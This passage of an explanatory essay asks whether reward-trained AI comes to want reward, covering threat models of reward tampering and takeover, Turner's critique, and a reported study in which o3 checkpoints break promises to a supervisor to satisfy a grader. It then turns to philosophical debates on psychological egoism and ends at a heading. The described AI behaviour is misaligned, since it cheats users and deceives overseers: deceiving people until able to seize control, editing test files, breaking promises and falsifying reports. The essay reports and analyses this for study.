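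*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes how this might happen on real hardware. An AI that had overwritten its reward would still need electricity and spare parts, so it might want control over much of the economy that supplies them. If people caught it tampering, they could shut it down, so it would behave well until it had a workable plan to take over. The prospect of tampering later would therefore give it reasons to protect itself and deceive people now. The paper calls tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously, which assumes that the agent maximizes a single quantity, its reward. LawZero, a research organization that Bengio co-leads, claims more modestly that training can leave systems with unwanted goals, either because they imitate human drives or because they want to maximize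 approval.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, treats whether training makes an AI want reward separately from whether such an AI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that strongly optimized its reward signal would kill us, because it could get a high signal by deceiving or replacing the people who provide it. He adds that human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would also learn to exploit those errors. But earlier in the list, he denies that training hard on a score gives an AI the goal of maximizing it, and cites the fact that evolution didn't give humans the goal of spreading their genes. Turner has criticized the list for assuming that reward becomes the AI's goal by definition. That criticism is hard to sustain, because Yudkowsky denies that training reliably produces this goal,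 so his warnings about reward apply only if an AI does come to optimize it.

### Mistaking the message for the goal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes how an agent could learn to want reward. The paper's idealized agent has to infer its goal from its observations, and reward is evidence about that goal.

Suppose a manager rates an office-cleaning robot each evening by typing a number from 0 to 10 into a terminal. The robot might conclude that its goal is a clean office or a high number in the terminal. Both hypotheses fit every rating so far. To test them, the robot could leave the floor dirty one evening and type in a 10 itself. It would then receive a 10, which only the terminal hypothesis predicted. No experiment could favour the clean-office hypothesis in the same way, because the rating the robot receives is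 always the number in the terminal.

Cohen defends the argument in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which goes through its six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
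3. It isn't strongly biased from the start towards the goal we want it to learn and against a goal that concerns the physical reward signal.
4. It can test one hypothesis against the other, and the test is cheap whichever of them is true.
5. If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

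The first four assumptions imply that the robot thinks of the terminal hypothesis, finds it worth testing, and comes to believe that its goal is a high number. The fifth implies that some course of action probably gives it lasting control of the terminal, and the sixth implies that people probably can't stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary for general readers, describes the outcome as a contest over resources in which the agent takes the energy that people need to grow food.

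Cohen thinks the argument would not apply to some agents. An agent that had only seen chess positions would probably believe that reward comes from winning at chess, a much simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. This breaks assumption 3. But Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world, and for them the memory cell is no longer a far-fetched idea. An agent that cares only about the near future may decide the experiment is not worthwhile, which breaks assumption 4. A penalty for straying from human-like behaviour, similar to the one developers use when they train language models, might break assumption 2, although Cohen expects it to become much less useful once AI outperforms people generally. Using deliberately optimistic probabilities, the essay puts the risk of existential catastrophe above 35 percent if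 developers deploy human-level AI by 2070.

Designers could also try to remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe design principles for doing this, including an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function and so gains nothing by rewriting it. Cohen replies that such an agent would still arrange to feed the function whichever observations score best, and that the proposed remedy requires a model of the world far better than anyone could write by hand.

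Assumption 1 is more contentious than it looks. It requires that the agent can form theories about where reward comes from, and that it looks for them because reward bears on its goal. An agent that just wants a clean office might understand the terminal perfectly and have no use for it. Whether training produces that agent or Cohen's depends on what reward does during training.

### What a reward changes

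REINFORCE is one of the simplest rules for training a policy with reward, and the algorithms that developers use on language models build on it. After the agent takes action a in situation s and earns reward r, the rule changes each parameter θ of the policy by

Δθ = α × r × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

where α is the learning rate and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The derivative shows how to adjust the parameter to make that action more likely, and the reward scales the adjustment.

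Suppose a policy chooses between left and right. It has a score x for left and y for right, and goes left with probability eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ). Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The agent goes left and gets a reward of 1, and the learning rate is also 1. The derivative of the log-probability of left is 0.5 for x and −0.5 for y, so the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. The new probability of left is

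e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73

A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27.

The trained policy consists of two scores. It doesn't receive the reward as an input and has no way to represent it. If we switched off training and disconnected the reward, the policy would still go left 73 percent of the time.

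In the formula for the training update, reward is a multiplier that strengthens whatever produced the action. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this its central point and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". The word "reward" makes people think of something pleasant that the agent must want.

Suppose a robot scores grabbing an object by adding up the weights on all active features, and always scores leaving it alone at 0. All weights start at 0. In a room with blue walls, the robot grabs a piece of trash and gets a reward of 1. The rule adds 0.5 to each of the weights on "trash in view" and "blue walls", because both features were active, and leaves the weights on inactive features unchanged. The reward therefore can't strengthen a feature for "this will earn reward" if the robot has no such feature or if it wasn't active. With more practice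 in rooms of other colours, the weight on "trash in view" would grow larger than the weight on "blue walls", and the robot would become a better cleaner without ever representing reward.

Suppose the robot later discovers the button that delivers its rewards. Turner sees no reason why the robot would press it. Training has strengthened its responses to trash, and pressing the button doesn't put any trash away. A robot that could foresee the effects of its training would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons and leave trash on the floor. Turner gives a similar explanation of why most people don't seek out addictive drugs.

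Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not favour agents that pursue reward over other agents that score as well, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. As long as this holds, training selects equally for pursuing reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects.

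Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but generally only if the agent tries every action in every situation again and again. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and a robot that did would soon wreck itself. The table-driven robot in the office pressed its button because it had bumped into the button often enough during training.

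In the 2022 essay, Turner allows that trained agents may come to care about reward secondarily, and predicts only that it won't be their main goal. According to a 2023 note, the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization, which adjust a policy directly rather than having it search through predicted outcomes.

### Policies that look for reward

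An agent that does search is called model-based. If it predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the most, reward guides its choices in a way it never could for the two-score policy. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead for this reason, but doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI. A partial case in practice is when developers have a language model write many answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest. The combined system does search for high reward, but only among the answers the language model wrote.

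The writer Gwern Branwen argues that the distinction offers less protection than it seems to, because model-free training can produce a policy that tracks its own rewards and changes its behavior to get more of them. In his example, one of two levers pays out. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if the payout moves to the right, it keeps pulling left until many more rounds of training change its behavior. Now suppose a network trained with the same kind of learning rule has a memory and receives its past payouts as input, and the payout switches sides from time to time during training. This network learns to try the other lever after perhaps five failures in a row, and it continues to do so after training has ended and its parameters are fixed.

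In a related argument against Turner, Cohen considers an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, the agent must notice what raises its reward and do more of that. Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward, and expects an agent that has found such an effective strategy to try it elsewhere.

These examples show that good performance can require an agent to use reward as information, but they don't quite show that the agent wants reward. A person playing a new game also watches the score to learn what counts as success, and may still see no point in editing the number on the screen. In the lever task and the video games, the agent can't raise the number without doing what the number measures, so it gets the same reward whichever of the two it cares about. Cohen objects to comparisons with people because humans have many innate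 drives, such as sexual attraction, that don't come from reward. On this view, our lack of interest in raw reward is weak evidence about an agent with no other source of goals. This is a fair objection to part of Turner's case, but language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either, since they also learn a great deal in pretraining.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, agrees with Turner that reinforcement learning doesn't by default produce policies that have reward as their objective, but thinks that they could wirehead anyway. On a real computer, "reward" could mean the reward program, the register that holds its output, or the transistors that store the register. A policy might have goals concerning any of these, just as it might have goals concerning trash. Some of the highest-scoring possible policies overwrite the register, and a powerful enough training algorithm will tend to find them,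 whether or not they "want reward" in any deeper sense. Gao concludes that whether training produces such a policy depends on how strong the algorithm is, how easy the tampering is, and which policies the algorithm finds most readily.

This shifts attention from the agent's desires to its training environment. If a model can access its own scoring program and tampering earns a high score, the REINFORCE rule will strengthen tampering just as it strengthened "left". Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

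### Language models have read about reward

Turner has since revised part of the argument. In 2022, Turner thought an agent was unlikely to think about reward early in training, and a thought that never occurs can't be reinforced. People, for example, come to value their friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and AI that seeks reward before their own reinforcement learning begins, so Turner now concedes that "this will get a high score" may be among their first thoughts in that training.

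In the trash-grabbing robot example, the model starts with a feature for "this will earn reward". Suppose we train it once on each of ten different tasks, and each time it takes an action that it correctly expects to earn a reward of 1. Two features are active every time, one specific to the task and one for expected reward. Each task-specific weight increases only once, by 0.5 or less, while the weight on expected reward increases ten times, to about 2.3. On an eleventh task, where the model has had no training, that weight alone raises the probability of the action it expects to earn reward from 0.50 to 0.91. A real network is far more complicated, but this example shows why training on a wide range of tasks could favour a general interest in the grader. Turner's 2022 essay also mentioned this possibility, in a passage about an agent that learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets.

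Turner gives two more reasons to think reward optimization is more likely than before. Models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act accordingly. Language models have also turned out to be easy to steer, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably train one.

Turner doesn't concede that the cheating seen in current models already refutes the original claim. Developers call this cheating reward hacking, a term that covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to complete the task as written. For example, a model asked to write a program may instead write a list of the answers that the tests expect. In reward optimization, the model pursues the score for its own sake, and might overwrite the scoring program to always return the maximum. Turner thinks that nearly all the cheating observed so far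 is specification gaming.

We can't tell which kind of behaviour we are looking at from a model's written reasoning alone. When a model writes "To get a higher reward, I should do X", reward may be its final goal. But it might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what AIs say in stories, or seeking reward as a step towards some other aim.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

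In 2024, Anthropic published an early test of reward tampering. The researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step from milder kinds of gaming towards rewriting its own reward function. Turner counts 8 rewrites in about 33,000 trials and reads this as support for the original prediction. But the model was much weaker than today's, and a model can care about its grader without tampering with it.

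In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research look for that more general tendency. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader usually rewards what developers want, so a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions normally behave alike. The researchers tell the two apart by changing the model's beliefs.

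Researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and blog posts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If the model's code follows the grader both times, the grader has more influence on it than the users. The documents described only what the grader and the users wanted, not how AI systems behave, so the model had no example to imitate.

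The researchers had to contrast two parties because a shift towards a single party's preference was no evidence that the model cared about that party. In earlier trials, they told a model about only one party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership would want to respect EU law, and adopted the style.

The team mainly studied OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, using four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. The grader's average influence relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoint, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Results changed comparatively little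 when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, these comparisons should have shifted as well.

The most striking experiment involved honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its word and completing the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed the two. The models broke their promises at these rates:

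| | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly sided with the grader against its developer's leadership. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

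The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87 percent doesn't mean that they taught the model to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had the larger effect and almost stopped the behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both mention honesty so often.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety group, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style choice in short programming tasks, swapping the preferences in the documents shifted the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, and shifted the cheating version 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.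 The documents didn't mention test files, so the cheating versions seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other models. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of its grader, and that suppressing them changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. In one o3 transcript, chosen as a vivid example, a user asks for an odd number, but the model can see a note that the grader rewards even ones, and it gives an even number. When the evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests.

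The policy with one score for left and one for right is therefore a poor guide to these models, which represent their graders and act partly on what they believe about them. But this kind of test can't show whether a model wants approval as a final goal or as a means to something else. A model would follow the grader if it valued high scores for their own sake, but also if it wanted them so that training wouldn't alter its other goals. The tendency also varies with context, and a model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in ordinary conversation. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply more widely.

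### Would an AI seize its reward?

It doesn't follow that any capable system trained with reward will seize its reward. Reinforcement learning can work on a policy that has no representation of reward, and when a policy does represent it, other goals may fit the same training history. The claim is much more defensible for an agent that wants reward for its own sake, cares about the distant future and could safely take control of the reward's source, because that agent would have a strong reason to do so.

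The o3 results make the first part of that condition more plausible than it was in 2022, but they leave much open, including why a model follows its grader. If it does so only to protect some other goal, it has no use for a register full of high numbers. Once graders lose their power over it, it will stop trying to please them and pursue the other goal. That goal, rather than a desire for reward, would then be the source of danger, and it could be just as dangerous.

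How far ahead the agent plans also matters. Training usually grades a language model at the end of each task, so the model might want only a high grade on its current task. It could still tamper with that task's grader if this were easy, but it would have little reason to take over a power grid to secure future grades. Cohen's argument assumes an agent that plans over the long term, and Cohen expects many developers to want one.

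It also matters what the model takes reward to be. It might want the grader to judge its answer to be good, or it might want the register to hold a high number. The two coincide throughout training, but someone who rewires the register can make the number high whatever the grader judges. A model with the first goal would have no reason to do so. Ring and Orseau specified the second goal by defining their agent's utility as the number in its input. A trained network's goal depends on which generalization the network happened to learn.

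Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has described a result that would refute this. Given a clear choice, a model would have to choose more reward over completing the task in more than 70 percent of cases, across many kinds of task. It would have to do so by interfering with the reward signal itself, without having been instructed or specially trained to. In the promise experiment, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task and did not interfere with the reward signal.

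## Psychological egoism: the claim that one's own satisfaction is the only final aim

When a model breaks a promise in order to finish a task, we can ask whether it wanted the task done or the approval that comes with finishing. Philosophers have argued for centuries over a similar question about people. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Pam risks her life to save Jim from a burning office building. She seems to have done it for Jim's sake, but a psychological egoist would reply that she ultimately wanted something for herself, such as feeling like a hero or avoiding blame for leaving him there.

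Psychological egoism offers a third argument that AI agents maximize a single quantity, besides those from consistent choice and training by reward. If any agent that acts on its own desires must ultimately pursue only its own satisfaction, then an AI agent must too, and anything else it seems to care about is only a means to that end.

### What egoists and altruists disagree about

The dispute is about final aims, the things a person wants for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. Her resulting desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, because she has it only for the sake of the espresso. If every desire were instrumental, the explanation of her desires would go on forever or run in a circle, so she must want some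 things for their own sake.

With that distinction, we can state the positions:

- Psychological egoism: each person's only final aim is their own good.
- Psychological hedonism: each person's only final aim is their own pleasure and the absence of pain. This is the best-known form of egoism.
- Psychological altruism: some people sometimes have another person's good as a final aim.

These are claims about what people want, not about what they ought to want. Egoists accept that Pam wanted to save Jim but deny that she wanted it for its own sake.

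A single exception would refute egoism, even if the motive weren't altruistic. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants, for its own sake, chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. He might arrange for it in his will, to take place after his death, when he can't enjoy it. Someone who ruins himself to harm an enemy may also have a final aim other than his own good. Such people would be neither egoists nor altruists, so egoism and altruism could both be false.

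An egoist also need not maximize a single quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) points out that a weak-willed person can aim at her own good and still fail to do what would serve it best. And if her good includes knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, she may have no common scale for them. Conversely, someone could rank every outcome on a single scale and give her own welfare no weight. Hedonism comes closest to maximizing a single quantity, provided that pleasures and pains add up to one total.

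### Arguments for egoism

Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are the philosophers most often counted as psychological egoists, though neither argued much for the view. In *Psychological Egoism*, Feinberg (1978) collected the usual arguments for it and then criticized them.

One argument for psychological egoism starts from the truism that whenever Pam acts deliberately, she acts on a desire of her own and, if she succeeds, satisfies it. So whatever she does, she seems to be seeking her own satisfaction. A related argument is that people usually feel pleasure when they get what they want, which suggests that they wanted the pleasure all along.

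Another argument for egoism is that it is simple, since one kind of motive could explain why people work hard (to please the boss), return lost wallets (to avoid guilt) and thank their hosts (to avoid disapproval). But simplicity is at best a way to choose between theories that explain the evidence equally well, and it isn't obvious that egoism is simpler. It attributes fewer kinds of final desire to people than a theory that allows altruism, but more beliefs, since it has to explain every helpful act by a belief about how the act will benefit the person who does it.

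Another argument is that children may learn to care about others only as a way to get praise and avoid punishment, since adults use both to teach them to share and tell the truth. There is some evidence against this. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children as young as 14 months will help someone who seems to need it. In related experiments, toddlers crossed a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. These experiments don't rule out that parents had already rewarded the children for helping, or that the children wanted approval.

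The argument from upbringing has a deeper problem, even if rewards do teach children to be kind. Suppose infants care only about themselves, learn that helping is rewarded, and eventually help for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism notes that this story contradicts egoism, because it ends with people who have a final aim other than their own welfare. An egoist would have to show that concern for others never becomes independent of self-interest, for example by showing that it fades once the rewards stop. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote thought that the behaviourist psychology of the time gave some reason to believe this. Psychologists have since largely abandoned behaviourism, and the encyclopedia entry reports no good evidence that such concern generally fades.

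Finally, egoists argue that people deceive themselves about their motives. A donor who believes he is generous may really want admiration. Feinberg finds no logical mistake in this argument, but points out that it would take a great deal of evidence to get from "people are often wrong about their motives" to "every apparently unselfish motive is selfish".

### My desire and what it is for

Feinberg grants the truism that every deliberate act comes from some motive of the agent's own, but replies that we can't infer what a desire is for from whose desire it is. To establish egoism, we would need to show that every such motive is of one particular kind. If we called an act selfish just because the agent wanted to do it, an unselfish act would have to be one that nobody wanted to do.

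The word "satisfaction" has two senses, which makes the mistake easy to miss. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, while a person is satisfied when she feels content. Someone who leaves money to a school in her will wants the school to do well after her death. If it does, her desire is satisfied, but she isn't there to feel content. Feinberg adds that people often get exactly what they wanted and feel no contentment at all.

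If an egoist holds that people want only satisfaction, and "satisfaction" just means getting what one wants, then people have nothing to want. Pam's only desire would be to satisfy her desires, which would themselves be desires for satisfaction, and so on without end. An egoist can stop this regress by saying that people aim at a feeling, like the pleasure of a warm bath. That is a meaningful claim, but the truism doesn't support it, and Feinberg thinks everyday life refutes it. A hungry person usually wants the steak and the potatoes, and only a gourmet sits down mainly for the taste sensations.

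Feinberg also suspects egoists of protecting their theory from all evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. An egoist can say that the soldier did this because he couldn't have lived with the guilt of doing nothing. If the soldier had run away, the egoist could say that he wanted to live. A theory that fits whatever the soldier does can't predict what he will do. The recipe that awards a policy +1 for each of its own actions has the same problem, since it makes everything a maximizer. The egoist's theory also erases a distinction we care about, because if "selfish" means "doing what one most wants", this soldier is as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto the grenade to save himself.

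The objection that no evidence could count against egoism works against egoists who define self-interest as whatever a person wants. Other versions of egoism would be false if anyone had a final desire for something other than their own good. Such a desire is hard to detect, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this makes egoism difficult to test rather than meaningless. Altruists face the same difficulty, since they accept both selfish and altruistic motives and could also explain almost any act.

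### Pleasure as a by-product

The English bishop Joseph Butler published the most famous objection to hedonism in 1726. Butler argued that we enjoy eating food but not swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. If we wanted only pleasure, nothing would please us, so we must want other things too.

Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln that may not be true. Lincoln was telling a fellow coach passenger that all good deeds are selfish when he saw piglets drowning in a slough and heard their mother making a terrible noise. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. When his companion asked where the selfishness was in that, Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg asks why the rescue would have given Lincoln peace of mind if he cared nothing for the pigs.

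The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who reject egoism themselves, showed in their 1998 book *Unto Others* that Butler's conclusion doesn't follow. His argument supports this chain, where each arrow means "causes":

desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of it and add a link at the front:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

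Butler showed at most that we need desires for things other than pleasure, not that any of those desires are final. He could reach the stronger conclusion by assuming that pleasure requires a final desire for the thing that produces it, but the hedonist denies that assumption.

Butler's premise is also too strong, since we can enjoy the smell of a flower we had no wish to smell. Lincoln's distress needn't have come from a desire at all. The squealing might have bothered him the way a car alarm bothers someone with no interest in the car. If so, he would have been just as happy to stop hearing and thinking about the pigs, which an experiment could test.

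Butler's argument does show that egoists can't prove their case by pointing to the pleasure that follows an act. The psychologist William James compared this inference to concluding that an ocean liner crosses the Atlantic in order to burn coal, because it burns coal the whole way.

### The paradox of hedonism

People who single-mindedly pursue their own happiness tend not to find it. Feinberg imagines a man named Jones who wants only to be happy and has no interest in science, art, sport, nature, politics or other people. Because he cares about nothing else, Jones never becomes happy.

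This objection to egoism seems to confuse what people want with what would be good for them. Jones's misery is no evidence against the claim that he wants only happiness. In Feinberg's better version, some people are happy, happiness requires wanting something besides happiness, and so some people want something besides happiness. But the reply to Butler also applies here, because the other desires might be instrumental.

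That reply doesn't easily explain how a hedonist could act on the advice to care about other things. Suppose Jones takes up tennis because he has read that hobbies make people happy. If he keeps playing only to be happy, then according to the paradox, tennis won't help much. If he comes to love the game for its own sake, he has a second final aim, and hedonism is no longer true of him, even though he acquired that aim through a desire for happiness.

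### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside you would believe they were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

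If people care only about how their lives feel from the inside, it is hard to see why they would refuse. But they might refuse because they prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real lives. When he gave no details about those lives, roughly half chose to stay. Some egoists can also explain refusing, since someone who thinks that real friendship is better for her than the illusion of it can turn the machine down for her own sake.

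Sober and Wilson suggest another reply for the hedonist. When people think about plugging in, they dread losing their families and projects, and they feel relief when they decide against it. On this account, pleasure and pain still determine the choice. But this changes the theory from the claim that people aim at the most pleasant life to the claim that they choose whichever option feels better to think about. A feeling can guide a choice without being its aim. The dread is about losing one's family, and a pill that removed the dread would not prevent that loss. Similarly, the runner who paces herself with a watch relies on the forecast, but her aim is to finish fast.

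### Would evolution have made us egoists?

Evolution selects for genes that spread, but that doesn't make selfishness inevitable. Thirst, for example, helped our ancestors reproduce, but it is a desire for water rather than for descendants.

Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely egoistic motives. They consider how parental care could evolve. A hedonistic parent will want to help her child only if she notices that the child is in trouble, this causes her pain, and she believes that helping is the best way to relieve the pain. A parent who wants her child to do well for its own sake doesn't need the pain or the belief about how to relieve it. A parent with both motives has a backup if one fails.

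Some made-up numbers show how the argument works. If a hedonistic motive depends on three steps that each work 95 percent of the time, it produces care about 86 percent of the time. Suppose a direct desire to help works only 80 percent of the time. If the two fail independently, a parent with both fails to provide care only when both fail, about 3 percent of the time. Sober and Wilson think evolution could have produced either arrangement just as easily, and that having both motives would take no more energy, so selection would have favoured several final desires over one.

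Critics doubt that we can know enough about these probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism notes that evolution often does without backups, since people have only one liver. It also often works through feelings, as when fear makes us run from danger. And a direct desire to help a child, if too weak to compete with hunger or exhaustion, might produce less care than a strong aversion to the child's crying. An egoist could add that the belief that helping brings relief may be innate and so hard to shake that people almost never lose it. Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds none of Sober and Wilson's arguments convincing. *Altruism*, a 2010 handbook chapter he wrote with John Doris and Erica Roedder, reaches the same verdict on evolutionary arguments for egoism and argues that experiments are more promising.

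### Taking someone else's electric shocks

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades on those experiments. He started from the finding that people who feel empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. By "empathy" he meant warm, compassionate feelings toward the other person. Egoists can easily explain the finding, since empathy may be unpleasant and people may help to make it stop. Batson therefore looked for situations where someone who wanted to help and someone who only wanted relief would behave differently.

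In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine receive electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. The students thought they were watching her live on closed-circuit television, but Elaine was an actor on a recording. After two trials, she explained that a childhood accident had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

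The researchers varied two things. Some students had read a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests closely matched their own, which tends to increase empathy, while others had read one that was very different. And some students had to keep watching Elaine if they refused to trade places, while others were free to leave. These percentages agreed to take the shocks:

| | Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) |
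|---|---|---|
| Leaving was easy | 18% | 91% |
| Leaving was difficult | 64% | 82% |

Students who felt little empathy behaved as an egoist would expect. Most helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, and few helped if they could leave. Among the students who felt more empathy, ten of the eleven who could leave offered to take the shocks. If they had just wanted to end an unpleasant experience, many of them should have left.

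With eleven students in each group, one person's choice moves a percentage by nine points, so the difference between 91 and 82 percent is only one student and isn't meaningful. The drop from 64 to 18 percent, with no similar drop in the other column, is stronger evidence, and Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments that varied empathy and escape in other ways. In one exception, the researchers described the shocks as clearly painful, and even students with high empathy mostly helped only if leaving was difficult. These students may still have been concerned for the victim, because a person can want something for its own sake and still not want it enough to accept severe pain.

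An egoist can object that leaving the room doesn't end the distress, since someone who walked out on her own mother would keep thinking about her. To test this, the psychologist Eric Stocks and his colleagues varied whether participants expected to keep thinking about the person in need in a 2009 study. Empathy still led to helping when participants expected to forget the person easily.

Batson and others built further experiments around other selfish motives:

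| Possible selfish motive | What the researchers did | What people with high empathy did |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other people's disapproval | Kept the decision secret from everyone | Still helped more than people with low empathy |
| Avoiding guilt | Told participants that few others had volunteered | Helped no less |
| Feeling proud of having helped | Varied whether the participant was the one to help | Felt better if the need was gone, whoever had met it |
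| Getting rid of sadness | Promised a cheerful video whether or not they helped | Still tended to help |

In the secrecy experiment, for example, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could volunteer to spend time with her. In one version, they read her notes from a sealed envelope, replied in another sealed envelope, and learned that Janet would never know anyone had asked them. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings still offered her more time than students told to read objectively.

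### What the experiments prove

Sober and Wilson think that egoism can still explain the result in the last row of the table. A person who is sad about Elaine may not expect a funny video to cure that sadness, so she helps Elaine as a way of curing it.

In *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, May (2011) argues that this explanation is either implausible or not egoistic. It is implausible if it means that participants just want to feel better and believe that only helping will work, because they had every reason to think the video would cheer them up. May compares this to an experiment in which people hear a joke and then choose to watch a comedy. We would conclude that the joke put them in the mood for a comedy, not that it convinced them that nothing else is entertaining.

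The explanation might instead mean that participants specifically want their sadness about Elaine to be relieved by an improvement in her situation. That improvement is then part of what they want. To see why May thinks this isn't egoism, suppose that Liz wants, for its own sake, to play a game of tennis that she and her friend Tracy both enjoy. Liz benefits if she gets her wish, but she can't get it unless Tracy benefits too. Someone whose only final aim was her own good couldn't want this for its own sake.

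May concludes that we can reasonably reject egoism if the experiments have excluded every plausible explanation that is truly egoistic. He doesn't think the experiments show exactly what the participants wanted. The results fit a final desire that Elaine be better off, but they also fit one that connects her welfare with the participant's own relief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on egoism calls Batson's results "very bad news for psychological egoism", while its entry on altruism calls them impressive but not conclusive. The altruism entry suggests an explanation that nobody has tested systematically, that some participants help because they believe God punishes people for ignoring those they pity. These participants would have a selfish reason to help in every version of the experiment, since sealed envelopes don't hide anything from God. The psychologist Robert Cialdini worried more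 generally that excluding egoistic motives one at a time doesn't rule out different ones operating in different experiments.

Replications have supported only part of the argument. A preregistered 2018 study with 680 participants confirmed that empathy leads to helping, but that finding is compatible with egoism.

Defenders of altruism also have more to show, because people may help out of habit, or to follow a moral principle or a social norm. But these motives don't support the egoist's claim that people have a single final aim. Someone who keeps a promise because she thinks promises matter for their own sake isn't pursuing her own satisfaction or another person's welfare. Egoists can fall back on what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, the view that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small or the benefit goes to those close to them.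 That view may well be true, but egoists who adopt it give up the claim that people have only one final aim.

### Satisfaction and reward in AI

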